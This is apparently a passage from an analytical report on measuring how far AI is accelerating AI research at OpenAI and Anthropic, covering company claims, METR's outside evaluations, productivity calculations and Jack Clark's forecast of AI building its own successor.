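OpenAI's success rates are more informative. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. By this measure, success generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 70 of 100 such tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than 35 without help.

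Four to eight hours is at most one working day, whereas OpenAI's definition includes tasks that take a few days. The company found that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they presumably need even more on the longer ones. This need for steering doesn't contradict the announcement, because the definition requires human direction, and human interns also ask for help. But a goal that includes human direction is much easier to reach than full automation.

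OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's scheme, which divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, researchers were using them more for every category of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Several teams report that fewer colleagues now come to their office hours for help with experiments, and one team has ended its sessions to work on other improvements. But high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

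OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describing "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI's own description is of a more modest system that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. If the research still needs human supervision in 2028, OpenAI could declare this target met too without having fully automated AI research. A forecaster who treats the target date as a forecast of full automation would be reading too much into it.

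Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki published an essay about the growing dangers of AI around the time OpenAI announced its intern. In the essay, Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

### Why leading 26% of the work need not double the pace

Anthropic published its index of automated research on 17 September, eleven days after OpenAI's announcement. The index uses the six automation levels described earlier, and the 26% is the share of work at AL4, where Claude leads and people supervise. Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Anthropic built the measurement from internal work records such as Slack messages. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any part of the research Anthropic measured.

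Anthropic acknowledges some weaknesses in the method. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to judge work that AI produced. The share also depends on how Anthropic divides the work into tasks. If it counted a thousand small bug fixes as separate tasks and the choice of a new training method as one task, Claude could be credited with leading nearly all of the work.

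Five days later, in the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling.

| Claim in September 2026 | What it measures | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | Whether agents can do well-defined tasks under human direction | OpenAI, using an AI classifier for task success |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | How much of the work Claude mostly does while people supervise | Anthropic, from its work records |
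| AI has not caused a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace | How much faster AI makes its models improve | Anthropic, with some outside testing |

A simple calculation shows how the two Anthropic figures fit together. Suppose that Claude's lead on 26% of the work cuts the human time needed for it by four fifths. On another 64%, Claude collaborates and people need a third less time. They do the last 10% at their old pace. The work that used to take 100 hours of human time now takes

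26 × 0.2 + 64 × 0.67 + 10 ≈ 58 hours.

Each person therefore gets about 1.7 times as much done. Progress speeds up by less, because research also needs computing power. If labour has a third of the weight in research and can partly replace computing power (an elasticity of 1 in the earlier formula), progress speeds up by a factor of 1.7^(1/3), or about 20%. Doubling the pace would require people to get eight times as much done. All these time savings are invented, but they show that 26% and "less than double" can easily both be true of the same company.

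Checking can also take up some of the saved time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

The figures also differ because of timing. A finished model's improvement reflects the AI that helped make it, and the new model's own contribution comes later. Claude's share of the work had grown so quickly since February that most of the research behind a model released in September took place when that share was lower. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists this timing among the company's reasons for not treating a fourfold gain in staff productivity as a fourfold gain in progress. Anthropic had also confidently traced some of its gains to advances by human researchers, and some early reports of big wins from AI hadn't held up when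 the company investigated them.

Of these measures, the pace of progress best indicates whether AI research is about to speed up everything else, but it gives that signal late. A forecaster who wants early warning would also have to track the share of work, which can overstate progress.

### How outsiders checked the companies

Anthropic's evidence that its models remain below its thresholds has changed. Its standard tests of autonomous research used to help, but models now do so well on most of them that the company can no longer use the scores to distinguish a substitute for a junior researcher from something far better. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it therefore relied heavily on a staff survey, which covered, among other things, whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

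METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The conclusion might still have been correct, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way.

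Two months later, in *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi made the same complaint more bluntly, saying the company was "going on vibes" and showed no sign of fixing its tests. That is a little unfair as a description of the later assessments, which also use an index of benchmark results to measure the pace of progress.

Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) did some testing of its own. It divided the question of acceleration into two, which is helpful:

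- Would using Opus 5.5 now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research?
- Had AI already dramatically accelerated that research while the company was developing Opus 5.5?

A benchmark trend helps only with the question about the past. To help with the other question, METR gave the model five tasks over ten business days, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Anthropic says outside testing agreed with its own finding. But METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it hadn't tried to verify whether the model was below any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also review and edit the text, although METR approved the final version.

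In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR scored the runs. A forecast of automated coding that used such a figure would therefore depend partly on METR's scoring rules. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve what METR published, so the evaluation was external but not fully independent.

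A test on unpublished research comes closer to what a research company needs. METR and Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, and according to *Section 2* the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, where Opus 4.6 had found two. It couldn't have memorised the answer, because nobody had published it. But it was poor at judging ideas and testing its hypotheses, and it was overconfident in its conclusions. The testers had little time, so they may have underestimated its ability. The model was also given a question with a known answer, which is easier than deciding what to study. This fits OpenAI's finding that its agents do very little of the high-level planning.

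### Did Anthropic cross its threshold in the autumn?

The most thorough outside check came in November. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

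METR's estimate is close to the doubling that Anthropic didn't find in September. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. METR's figure is higher partly because METR could include newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Outsiders who could see only public models might have concluded that nothing had changed apart from a single jump.

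METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get this acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would bring the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times.

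| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace from AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times (low end of METR's range) | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 times (index since October 2025) | 1.7 times |
| 2.25 times | 2 times |
| 3 times (high end) | 2.6 times |

On these central figures Anthropic is slightly below its threshold, but AI's contribution would reach 2 times if the overall pace reached 2.25 times, which is well within METR's range. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of her colleagues' report, thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration looked already crossed. Her reading is reasonable, particularly because METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing, so an average over the past year would understate the current pace. But the evidence doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

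METR warns that progress during its comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher, the 1.9 times figure falls to 1.6, even though Anthropic's progress since then is the same. The index may also overstate progress, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI could be improving more slowly at everything else.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. In the calculation above, where labour has a third of the weight, a twelvefold gain for everyone would speed up progress 2.3-fold. The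 poll answers therefore don't contradict METR's estimate, although this calculation can't show that the answers are right.

METR's finding is about AI-assisted research. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. If AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast, losing AI would slow the company's research by about 42%. To pass Cotra's parity test, AI working alone would therefore have to manage more than 58% of the current pace, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that it could. Anthropic may have doubled its pace before AI could replace its researchers. METR had accused the company in February of overlooking this possibility, and a forecaster who waits for full automation would miss that speedup.

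The blogger thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation from the report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A trend in how much AI helps people also can't show when AI will be able to work without them. Still, the report should move forecasts earlier. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

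The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic was entitled to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In comments reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a fair worry, but it also means that evidence about crossing the threshold gets more sensitive, and so less public, as a company approaches it.

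McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its policy. The company would then again be judging whether it had met its own threshold. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. If these evaluators can publish a judgment that the company can't edit, they would be better placed than anyone so far to decide whether AI has doubled the pace.

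### Clark's forecast of AI that builds its successor

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, has made a forecast about a much higher threshold. He argued in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He means an AI system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". A company could meet this threshold without ever letting its AI try to build one, because the threshold only requires the capability.

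He didn't expect it in 2026, but he thought that within a year or two somebody might show a model training its successor from start to finish, at least with a model well behind the best. This could be harder with a frontier model, because these cost much more and depend on many people working extremely hard.

Clark based the forecast mainly on public information, including tests of skills that AI research needs.

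| Test | Earlier result | Newest result in Clark's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code behind a research paper and answer questions about the output | about 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Compete in 75 past machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Speed up a small training program | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |
| Train small open models to do better on benchmarks | none given | 25–28%, against 51% for human teams (April 2026) |

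A person would need four to eight hours to make the training program four times faster, so a 52-fold gain is remarkable. But speeding up programs like this suits AI unusually well, because a computer can measure the improvement immediately. The last test is closer to the work of an AI company, and the best systems scored only about half as well as people on it.

Clark's argument depends on his view that AI research rarely needs a radical new idea such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the time, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI can already do a vast amount of this engineering, perhaps all of it. He isn't sure how much of the remaining research it can do, and sees only preliminary signs of creativity, such as help with new proofs in mathematics. Even if AI stays uncreative, he expects it to be able to improve itself,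 though more slowly.

This last point weakens the link between his milestone and transformative AI. A system that builds its successor through slow, routine engineering would meet his definition, but it might not speed up AI progress at all if earlier progress had been fast because of human researchers' ideas. Cotra's causal argument applies fully only if the system builds its successor sooner than people could have, or builds a better one.

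The gap between small and frontier models raises the same problem. If a small model trained a slightly better small model in 2027, journalists could truthfully report that AI had built its own successor. This would be useful evidence about frontier models, because it would show that no step in the process requires a person. But an agent can try a thousand cheap training runs of a small model and keep the best one, whereas a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier run needs good judgment before it starts. METR and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview lacked judgment about which ideas deserve an expensive experiment.
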